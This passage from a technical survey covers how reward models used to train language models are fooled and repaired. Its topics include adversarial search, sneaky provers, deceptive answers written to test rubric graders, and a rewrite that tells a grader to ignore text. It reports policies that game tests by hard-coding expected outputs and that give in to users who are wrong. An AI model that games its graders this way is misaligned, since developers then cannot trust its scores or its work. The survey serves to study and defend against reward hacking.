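| Train a reward model | 32 | once | three times |
| Train the searching policy | 192 | – | twice |
| Train the final policy | 192 | once | once |
| Total | | 224 | 672 |

The search accounts for almost all of the extra hours. The total appears to leave out training the comparison model, which would add 32 hours if a developer had to do it.

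### Answers borrowed from other questions

A method that needs no search takes much less compute. In *RRM*, a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made new preference pairs by matching questions with answers to other questions. In ordinary preference data, both answers address the question, so a reward model can often pick the right one without considering the question. For example, the chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of the pairs in their data.

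When a new pair had one answer written for the question and one borrowed from a different question, they labelled the first as better, even if a judge had originally rejected it. When both answers were borrowed, they labelled the pair a tie.

Suppose one question asks for a soup recipe and another for advice on a job interview. A long, neatly formatted soup recipe is the preferred answer to the first question and the rejected answer to the second. Its length and formatting are the same in both pairs, so they can't predict the label, much as with Ding and colleagues' shuffled answers.

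For each question, the researchers borrowed both answers from each of two other questions. This gave 14 new pairs, eight that matched an original answer with a borrowed one and six that matched two borrowed answers. The 700,000 original pairs would have produced almost 10 million new ones, most of them too easy to teach the model much. So they scored a random half with the existing reward model and kept only the pairs where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs.

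Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. This was a bigger gain than Adv-RM's, but the two methods started from different models. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose by 14 points, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Policies trained with the new reward model wrote answers about 29% shorter. After adjusting for length, they won 52% of comparisons with GPT-4, while policies trained with the old reward model won 33%.

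The labelling rule can be wrong. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a reasonable answer to many harmful requests, and a joke borrowed from one prompt is a good answer to another that asks for a joke. Such cases are probably rare among 700,000 varied pairs but would be common in a narrow collection, such as one of similar safety questions.

Bukharin and colleagues tested borrowed answers as attacks and as training data. The attacks all failed, because the target reward model never scored a worse borrowed answer above a better answer. Training on borrowed answers still worked well, though policies trained with Adv-RM were much more stable. An answer can therefore be useful for training a reward model without fooling it. This may be because borrowed answers correct a general tendency to ignore the question, while Adv-RM's pairs correct particular errors. The two methods can be combined.

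### Known answers in place of disagreement

A program can often check whether a mathematical answer is right, so there is no need to infer this from a gap between two scores. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used such checks in a game between two models at OpenAI. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to primary school mathematics problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. The prover was told to be either "helpful", by writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept, or "sneaky", by writing wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

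The sneaky prover does the same job as Adv-RM's searching policy and has a similar reward. A wrong solution that the verifier scores 0.8 above the batch average earns 0.8, while a correct solution with the same score gets −0.8. Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. As with Adv-RM's threshold, a solution has to score high enough before its correctness affects the reward. When the researchers tried a version that put correctness first, training went less well.

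In every round they trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from all the earlier provers, then trained the prover against it. To test the verifiers, they also trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. After the initial round, none of these sneaky provers could fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Two of the three could still fool a verifier with a thousandth until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, possibly because a prover of the same size can predict its mistakes more easily.

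Because this game uses known answers, it can find errors that every available grader makes, which Adv-RM can't do. But it only works on tasks that have known answers, so it can't be used to train a reward model for essays or advice. It also checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct.

As training in the game went on, people under time limits also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. But that prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that is easy to check.

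*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) extended the approach to graders that check every step of a solution. A generator rewrites a correct step and earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the grader accepts it, 0 if the grader catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program decides which steps are wrong by comparing their wording, names and numbers, and order of operations with a reference solution. The program could mistake an unusual but valid step for an error. To keep the grader able to catch earlier kinds of errors, the researchers trained it on wrong steps from past generators as well as the current one.

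Juneja and colleagues then had language models solve problems with the grader's guidance. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best earlier grader of this kind, but a plain average of their results on five mathematics benchmarks gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

### When the search no longer succeeds

Bukharin and colleagues' search failed after two rounds, which is good evidence that the training fixed the errors this search can find, but much weaker evidence that few errors remain.

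One reason is that the search depends on the comparison model. Each round of retraining moves the target's scores closer to the comparison model's on answers where the two had differed. Once the scores match, the policy is no longer rewarded for finding those answers, even if both models are wrong. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss an error that all its reward models share.

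*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) tested Adv-RM on errors of this kind. Many people prefer answers that agree with them, so two reward models trained on their choices may both learn to reward agreement. The researchers measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, and how often it cheated on a programming task, for instance by hard-coding the tests' expected outputs. The results below are for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B.

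| Training | Gives in to the user | Cheats on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None with a reward model | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Conventional reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on another search's finds | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Reward reduced by an auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed about 60% of the increase in giving in and 39% of the increase in cheating, but the resulting policy still cheats more than a third of the time.

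The auditor in the last row is Beigi and colleagues' own method, so they had an interest in its doing well. It is a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a high-scoring answer is actually good. During policy training, the reward is multiplied by a power of that probability. The average probability was 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploitative ones. Squaring these gives 0.79 and 0.04, so a good answer keeps most of its reward and an exploitative one keeps almost none. The auditor stays fixed while the final policy trains, so a policy might learn to get around it. Beigi and colleagues make a similar criticism of retraining, which they see as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around.

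The result of a search also depends on what kinds of change it tries and how long it runs. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM against standard attacks that edit a text bit by bit. They trained their own reward models against several such attacks and tested each model on all of them. An attack succeeded if it made a rejected answer score higher than the chosen one within 512 edits.

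| Reward model | Typing errors and moved words | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Swaps proposed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Trained against gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Trained against several attacks | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Training against one kind of word swap made that attack much less successful but barely affected another kind. Swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded almost every time, even against the model trained on several attacks, although they now took 83 edits on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues found that with a smaller limit on edits, the same models looked much more robust than they were. A report that an attack no longer succeeds therefore means little unless it also states how extensive the search was.

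The training still has some use despite these failures. In comparisons judged by a language model, policies trained with the more robust reward models beat those trained with the ordinary one by 46% to 40% in one setting and 46% to 43% in another, and the remaining comparisons were ties. They also stayed closer to their starting point. A policy in training searches for errors less thoroughly than a dedicated attack does, so a reward model that is easy to attack can still be good enough to train with.

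Trying random text is much less effective than searching for a reward model's errors. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a top-ranked reward model gave average scores of −3.42 to random text, 17.48 to GPT-5's answers, and 33.64 and 43.78 to two kinds of optimised unreadable text.

More recent work also finds errors in readable answers. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test of 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that exploits a known weakness. All eight reward models tested failed badly on some of the 13 kinds of weakness. To fix this without retraining, *HARVE* uses a small set of such pairs to identify the internal features associated with exploitative answers, then edits the reward model's last layer so that those features affect the score less. According to *HARVE*, this works better than fine-tuning.

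### Good answers that score too low

Adv-RM searches only for bad answers with high scores. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) also searches for good answers with low scores, and its method needs no comparison model.

Their method, REFORM, builds an answer one token at a time. A policy trained to write good answers proposes several likely next tokens, and the program picks one that lowers the reward model's score, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. The finished answer should still be good, because every token came from the policy's suggestions. To find bad answers with high scores, the researchers train a policy on preferences with the labels swapped and pick tokens that raise the score.

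The researchers kept only the answers that the reward model ranked incorrectly and added them to the training data with the correct ranking. This increased one collection by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas RRM's method would have expanded it to 340,296. The new reward model was, on average, less affected by padding, repetition and misspelling. Its accuracy on unaltered answers fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one collection and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each collection had 512 test examples, so these drops amount to about three and nine examples, respectively.

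The label here depends on which policy wrote the answer. A good policy can still write a bad answer, and choosing the lowest-scoring token at each step may make that more likely, since a low score is sometimes deserved. Pathmanathan and Huang used language models to check how often the answers were as good or bad as intended, but trained on the answers without human labels. They suggest having people label the answers before training. This would take far less work than asking people to find the errors, because the search has already narrowed the choice to a few thousand answers.

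## Rewriting answers to find what a reward model responds to

A search such as Adv-RM's finds answers that score too high but doesn't identify which property raised the score. In a controlled rewrite, a researcher changes one suspected property of an answer, keeps the answer's quality the same, and scores both versions. If the score changes, the reward model responds to the property itself.

Suppose a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model that should reach about 70%. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give a plain answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy", and a polished version, "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". Changing 70% to 50% in each makes two wrong answers. A reward model might score the four like this (the scores are invented):

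| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Polishing adds 0.8 to the reward whether or not the answer is right, while correctness adds only 0.4, so the polished wrong answer scores higher than the plain correct one. This flaw might never show up in ordinary preference data, because good answers are often both correct and well written, and the reward model rightly ranks a polished correct answer above a plain wrong one.

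### Twenty-eight kinds of rewrite

To build reWordBench, Wu and colleagues rewrote the answer pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways. Some rewrites follow a fixed template, such as putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise through paraphrases, typing errors or translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program.

It's hard to alter an answer without affecting its quality at all. For example, adding ten quotation marks to each side of an answer doesn't change its meaning but makes it look odd, so a slightly lower score would be fair. Wu and colleagues therefore usually made the same change to both answers in a pair and checked whether the reward model still preferred the better one.

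They tested 11 models as reward models, including GPT-4o. Accuracy fell substantially across models and rewrites, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven models that output a score, the one that did best on the original pairs was no longer the best on 18 of the 28 rewrites.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The scores of correct solutions fell and those of wrong solutions rose, so part of the original accuracy came from recognising the format. The model must also have used something else, because 73% is still well above chance.

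### Scoring an answer and its paraphrase alike

To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each training answer and added a second term to the loss:

loss = (R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

Here x is the question, y the answer, s the score it should get and y′ the paraphrase. The weight α was usually 10. Suppose an answer should get 4, and the reward model gives it 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.3. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 2.5, so training mostly pulls the two scores together. Adding the paraphrase as another training answer with a target of 4 would give a total loss of only 0.53. Wu and colleagues tried that too, and it helped less.

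The table compares a conventionally trained reward model with one trained using the added term.

| Pairs | Accuracy lost on paraphrases (points) | Accuracy lost on other rewrites (points) | Accuracy on all rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 | 75.3% → 73.1% |
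| Mathematics and coding | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases reduced the damage from other rewrites in all four groups, but it hardly helped with paraphrases themselves on difficult chat or on mathematics and coding. The added term may work partly by making scores less sensitive to small changes of any kind. On safety, accuracy fell on both the original and the rewritten pairs. The gap between them narrowed only because accuracy on the original pairs fell further, from 84.6% to 78.9%.

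One rewrite, very unlike a paraphrase, inserts the better answer into the question along with an instruction to ignore it. The added term also helped a great deal here. Without it, the rewrite lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%. With α raised to 20, accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 72.0%.

The more robust reward model was also better at choosing answers. Wu and colleagues generated 64 answers per question and had each reward model pick one. Language-model judges preferred the robust model's choices, and policies trained on them, in up to 59% of comparisons. Longer answers don't explain this, because the robust model still won 52% to 58% of comparisons between answers within three tokens of each other in length.

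### Letting a model suggest what to test

Wu and colleagues had to think of every rewrite in advance. By contrast, He and colleagues trained a language model, the explainer, to suggest properties. It reads a question and two answers and proposes reasons why the reward model scored one of them higher, for example that the higher-scoring answer uses bullet points.

The researchers tested each suggestion with two rewrites. If the suggestion is right, adding the property to the lower-scored answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored answer should lower its score. They then trained the explainer to prefer suggestions that passed both tests over those that didn't. On one reward model, 48.4% of suggestions from the best trained explainer passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's.

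A pass is only modest evidence for any single suggestion, because any movement in the right direction counts, however small. If rewrites moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of suggestions would still pass.

Some rewrites change more than one thing. One low-scoring answer to "Why can cattle fly?" contained a muddled sentence implying that cattle have wings. A rewrite added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The rewrite was meant to test the effect of answering directly before giving context, but it also made the correct answer much clearer, and the reward model may have been responding to either change.

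### Six properties and one answer

He and colleagues then looked for biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. The explainer suggested properties for 50 pairs of answers. The researchers kept a suggestion only if it passed both rewrites and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with people. The second condition matters because a property that leads a reward model to the answer people prefer may be a real merit. But it also leaves little data, since if the model disagreed with people on a quarter of the pairs, the results would rest on about a dozen pairs.

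GPT-5.5 merged and filtered the remaining suggestions into six properties. He and colleagues illustrate all six by rewriting the plain answer about 70% accuracy.

| Property | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the estimate in other words |
| Polished wording | Uses "anticipate" and "approximately" |
| Restating the question | Begins with the earlier accuracy and the update |
| Broadening the scope | Brings in precision and recall, which the user didn't ask about |
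| Assertive wording | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
| Numerical uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate |

The last property can improve an answer. According to the full question, accuracy varies by about two points between runs, so an answer giving a range of 68–72% would be better than the plain one. The rewrite's range of 80–90% has no basis in the question and should get no credit. A reward model trained to mark down all numerical uncertainty would penalise both ranges.

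### Training on the rewritten answers

For each property, He and colleagues sampled 500 pairs from an ordinary preference dataset. GPT-4o added the property to the rejected answer, changing as little else as possible, and left the chosen answer unchanged. In a separate call, GPT-4o checked that the chosen answer was still better and that only the rejected one had the property. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 pairs, about a quarter, passed this check and a length filter.

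The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and fine-tuned the reward model. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. They repeated this with two other reward models, each with its own list of properties. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench (the test of known weaknesses introduced with *HARVE*), on JudgeBiasBench, and on JudgeBench, which measures general grading ability.

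| Reward model | Further training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| | Half rewritten pairs | 77.8% | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| | Half rewritten pairs | 78.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% |
| Skywork 1.7B | None | 76.9% | 75.8% | 70.7% |
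| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6% | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| | Half rewritten pairs | 78.0% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

For the first two models, the rewritten pairs clearly helped on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary pairs accounted for less than half of the gain, compared with more than half on RewardHackBench. For the Skywork model, which started out strongest, the rewritten pairs added less than half a point on either test.

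On RewardHackBench's flattering answers, ordinary pairs lowered accuracy for all three models, while the rewritten pairs raised it above the starting level for two of them. In the style category, the rewritten pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any model, even though several of the six properties concern style.

Training on these pairs could also make the reward model overcorrect. The added property always appears in the worse answer, so the model can lower its loss by penalising the property wherever it occurs. Ding and colleagues' shuffled answers avoided this problem because the same words appeared in both good and bad answers. The ordinary pairs in He and colleagues' mixture reduce the risk. But the tests use fixed pairs of answers, so they can't show how a policy would behave when trained against the corrected reward model.

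### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Correcting one bias can lead a policy to exploit another, according to Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a policy with 3 billion parameters against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = R(x, y) − λ × tokens / 100

At λ = 8, an answer gains four points by being 50 tokens shorter. The researchers ran the training four times at each of three settings. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the largest penalty.

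| Average result | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence stated by the policy (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

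The reason for the damage is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models score confident answers higher and that hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty adds to the pressure to sound sure. But stated confidence rose only slightly, and short answers may also be less accurate because they leave out useful reasoning.

Flattery, another likely side effect, did not increase significantly. The researchers had examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who described conflicts in which they were at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length might have favoured them.

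### Why a fixed test can miss the side effect

Lamparth and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of traits such as length and confidence, and the traits follow bell curves in the starting policy's answers. If a correction removes a weight w on length, the trained policy's average confidence changes by

change in confidence = −w × cov(length, confidence) / β

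The covariance is negative if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be less confident. β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. With w = 0.5, a covariance of −0.2 and β = 0.5, confidence rises by 0.2. If the covariance is zero, confidence doesn't change.

The covariance depends on the policy, so it can't be measured from a fixed set of answers written by other models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, correction and test answers can lead to four different outcomes with four starting policies, ranging from a clean improvement to a worse policy. Every score on the test answers is identical in the four cases, even if the true quality of each answer is known. Like Fluri's result on low average error, this proof shows that such outcomes are possible but doesn't establish how often they occur.

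A developer can detect a shift to another bias by using the corrected reward model to train a policy or choose among its answers, then measuring both quality and the traits that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, with two or more different starting policies. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out such a shift. Twelve showed better policies but didn't report the other traits.

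### Biases that yield to a simple correction

Two months earlier, an overlapping team had tested which biases a simple correction can remove (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026, *One Bias After Another*). For each of a set of school arithmetic questions, they used three answers: a correct one, a wrong one, and a padded version of the correct one. Padding raised the correct answers' average length from 171 words to 477. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded.

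Of the five reward models tested, the oldest favoured padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, had overcorrected towards short answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues' correction works on the vector **h** that a reward model computes for each answer just before scoring it. They subtract the average vector of the short correct answers from that of the padded ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction **p** that represents length. They then remove that direction from every answer:

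**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

If **h** is (3, 2) and **p** is (0, 1), the corrected vector is (3, 0), so the second number no longer affects the score.

The corrections reduced biases related to length and hedging and, for some models, a bias towards options in a certain position. Before the corrections, an expression of uncertainty in the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

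Other biases persisted. On questions where a reward model normally ranked the correct answer first, the researchers had the user suggest a wrong one. The models then favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The correction couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Weak preferences for the writing style of particular language models also remained.

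Fein and colleagues partly answered the objection about fixed tests by using their length correction to choose among 64 answers per question. On arithmetic, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. When Lamparth and colleagues retested the correction, it improved the chosen answers for four of five reward models.

They also tested an earlier correction that adjusts scores for length across a whole dataset, which reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. On one dataset, however, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers within individual questions, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Choosing an answer means comparing answers to the same question, so the correlation should be checked within each question rather than across the whole dataset. These tests are closer to real use than tests on fixed pairs,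 but choosing among 64 answers is a much weaker search than training a policy.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

The reward models in Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, compute the final score as a weighted sum of the numbers in **h**, with weights **w**. For such a model, removing a direction from **h** has the same effect on the score as removing it from **w**. Liu and colleagues edit the weights directly and adjust the strength of each edit, λ:

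**w**′ = **w** − λ (**w** · **c** / **c** · **c**) **c**

Here **c** is the direction in which **h** changes with a given property. The method covers seven properties chosen in advance, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. Controlled rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions of the same answer, establish the direction for each property. The learned measure of a property moved the right way for 99% of rewrites with training on these rewrites, and for 75% without it.

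For each new dataset, a program ranks the properties by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies one or more of the top edits. The program is cheap to use because it needs no human labels, but without them it can't tell whether a property biases the scores or makes the answers better. If longer answers in a dataset are better, the scores should vary with length, and the program may still correct for it.

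The table gives average accuracy for five reward models on three tests of bias.

| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Further training on rewritten pairs | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

Editing worked better than the researchers' version of training on rewrites. The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from pairs in which style conflicts with people's choice. The resulting score of 50.8% is about what guessing would achieve, so the edits removed a harmful preference but did not make the models good judges of these pairs. The test also can't detect overcorrection, because a model that penalised style would do well when every pair contains this conflict.

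Choosing an edit for each dataset worked better than using the same edit on every dataset in two of the three tests. The edit that worked best on the original data gained 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points when applied to every dataset, while a single edit chosen for each dataset gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

Liu and colleagues also trained two policies, from different model families, with both the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. The edited version led to shorter answers, with 285 words instead of 331 for one policy and 291 instead of 318 for the other. A language-model judge detected less flattery in both and rated quality as slightly higher for the first policy and unchanged for the second. This answers part of Lamparth and colleagues' objection, because flattery fell along with length. But the main comparison doesn't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, both of which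 got worse under the length penalty.

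## Writing deliberate failures to test a reward before training

A developer can also use synthetic answers only to test the grader, before any policy trains against it. At that stage, fixing an error means changing a prompt or some code. Once a policy has learned to exploit the error, as in the mathematics runs that ended in lone braces and gibberish, the developer usually has to discard the policy too.

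Researchers at Huawei wrote failing answers to test a rubric grader. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes RLR3, a method for training models to answer questions about images, such as which book in a price list is the cheapest. Each question has its own rubric, and an answer that fails even one essential criterion, such as naming the right book, gets a reward of zero.

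### Four kinds of failure

The researchers made 250 failing answers of each of four kinds. Some discussed the problem but never gave a final answer, some were fluent but off-topic, and some were plausible but wrong. For the fourth kind, they first searched for patterns that earned undeserved credit from the grader and found three: impressive jargon in place of the answer, elaborate mathematics with an unsupported claim that it simplifies to the right result, and mostly sound reasoning that ends in the wrong choice.

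One question shows a diagram of a power plant and asks which component uses coal and water to make steam. The correct answer is the boiler. The deceptive answer describes the process at length, mentions a "main heat exchange vessel" and adds that the exact label depends on the diagram. A language-model judge flagged the missing word "boiler" but gave full credit because the description matched what a boiler does. GPT-4 had made the same mistake when grading medical examinees.

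A failing answer can still meet some criteria, such as by reading a chart correctly before choosing the wrong option. If every failing answer were expected to score zero, the credit it deserved would count as a false positive. So for the first three kinds, the language model that wrote each answer also recorded what the answer stated on every criterion and how much credit it deserved. Two language models then independently checked that these records matched the answer and that the answer failed in the intended way. A program removed answers that were correct by accident.

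Yu and colleagues report no human check, and models can be poor at this kind of work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a judge decided whether new software tests would block known wrong programs. Running the tests showed that 30 of its 61 "blocked" verdicts were wrong. Checking whether an answer names a boiler is much easier than predicting what a program will do, so the error rate here is probably far lower, though not zero.

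### Hiding the answer and the image

RLR3 gives the language model as little to decide as possible. If a criterion concerns a value a program can compare, such as a number, a time or an option letter, the model only extracts that value from the answer, and a rule compares it with the correct one. If the correct value is 4/6 and the model extracts 2/3, the answer gets credit because the two are equal. If the answer states no value, the model returns an empty string and the criterion scores zero, as happened with the boiler.

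About 61% of the criteria in the grader's test data work this way. For the rest, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference, the language model acts as a judge and gives no, half or full credit.

The extractor may return a value but not a judgment. Otherwise a developer could ask it whether the answer correctly describes a man in a red hat, then use a rule to check that it returned "true". The rule would add nothing, because the language model would already have judged the answer.

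The researchers also limited what the extractor and the judge could see. The extractor doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it. The judge does see the written reference, because it needs it. Neither sees the image, because a model looking at the price list might find the cheapest book itself and attribute it to the answer. Zhao and colleagues had hidden the question from mathematics judges for much the same reason.

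The table compares the full design with versions that lack one protection. The rates are for individual criteria rather than whole answers.

| | Full design | Image shown | Correct value shown | No rule check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: no final answer | 11.5% | 14.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| False positives: off-topic | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| False positives: plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
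| False positives: deceptive | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Hiding the correct value cut false positives by about a fifth on deceptive answers and by just over a quarter on answers with no conclusion. The rule check helped almost as much, and hiding the image helped less. With 250 answers of each kind, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed. A developer who looked only at that measure would have chosen the version without the rule check, which accepted more failures of every kind.

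The full design still wrongly credited 18.0% of criteria on deceptive answers. The rate was higher for criteria checked by rule (21.4%) than for those left to the judge (13.7%), although the two groups cover different things. Hiding the correct value stops the extractor from copying it, but the extractor can still infer the answer from the question and the working, then report it as if the response had stated it.

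### Changing the task or retraining the grader

Yu and colleagues also retrained the grader on labels that combined the verdicts of several stronger models. This raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%. Part of the gain came from learning to choose the right kind of check, which the original model did 82.0% of the time and the retrained model did every time.

Retraining therefore made a large difference on ordinary answers, while the choice of task and information mattered mainly on failures. A retrained grader may repeat its old mistakes on an answer unlike its training data, but an extractor can never copy a value it doesn't receive, though it can still make other mistakes. The researchers did not train the grader on the written failures, so their results can't show whether adversarial training would have reduced false positives more than hiding the answer did.

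Policies trained with RLR3 scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. This compares two whole reward systems. Yu and colleagues do not report training a policy with the correct value exposed, so the effect on training of hiding that value is unknown.

Separate evidence suggests that policies exploit graders that fill in missing answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions and had three stronger models recheck the credit the grader gave. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all their runs, about 35% of the wrongly credited criteria involved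 content that the answer only implied or left out.

Judges who used the rubric preferred the answers of the policy trained with the stronger grader, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. This problem comes from what the rubric leaves out. RLR3's written failures can't expose it because they test whether the grader applies the rubric correctly.

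### Twenty-eight attacks on a draft reward

A reward made entirely of rules can also contain errors. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek when the question is in Greek. It did so, but left out the requested answer line on 24.1% of questions. To correct this and other faults, they wrote a reward with five parts and no language-model judge. Four parts checked whether the number was right, the reasoning was in the right language, the answer line was present and the model had finished within the length limit. The fifth checked whether it obeyed an explicit instruction to reason in a particular language.

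Before training, they wrote 28 attacks that the reward had to withstand. These included an answer line with no reasoning, a series of different numbers, and English text disguised as code. Some tests compared two answers and required the one that disobeyed the language instruction to score strictly lower than the one that obeyed it.

The attacks exposed three exploits in the researchers' draft reward. In one, fluent reasoning that contained no calculation earned full marks. The researchers then required the reasoning to include at least one intermediate value other than the final answer before it could earn credit for language or format. They chose not to set a minimum length because a policy could meet it with more filler. The new rule will probably deny this credit to some correct one-step solutions, which may have no intermediate value to show.

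Rereading old code also showed that the researchers' existing scorer misread Greek numbers. It read 17.500, the Greek form of seventeen thousand five hundred, as 17.5, and so had marked five correct answers wrong out of 1,100. It also read 3,5, the Greek form of three and a half, as 35, which could make a wrong answer count as right. Tests written with English numbers would not have revealed either error.

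### A fault that the attacks could not reveal

In a pilot run, the program that called the reward did not give it the language instruction. The reward had no instruction to check against, so it scored that part as zero for every answer and reported no error. The attacks could not catch this because the fault was outside the reward's rules. A test that supplies the instruction will pass even if the training program omits it.

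The fault could easily have led the researchers to conclude wrongly that rewarding a policy for obeying instructions had no effect. With the instruction missing, a policy trained with that part of the reward would have received the same training as one trained without it. In the final experiment, when told to reason in English, the policy rewarded for obeying did so on 53.9% of Greek questions, compared with 45.9% for the other policy. The researchers now stop the trainer from starting if the data contain no instructions of this kind, and check afterwards that the instructions reached the reward.

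Training with the simplest version of the reward reduced the share of answers without the requested line from 24.1% to 2.5%. A control policy trained with random rewards stayed at 22.1%, so the improvement came from the reward and not just from further training.

This is weaker evidence that the reward is hard to exploit, because each policy generated only 16,000 answers, whereas Huang and colleagues' policy generated millions before it found its exploit.

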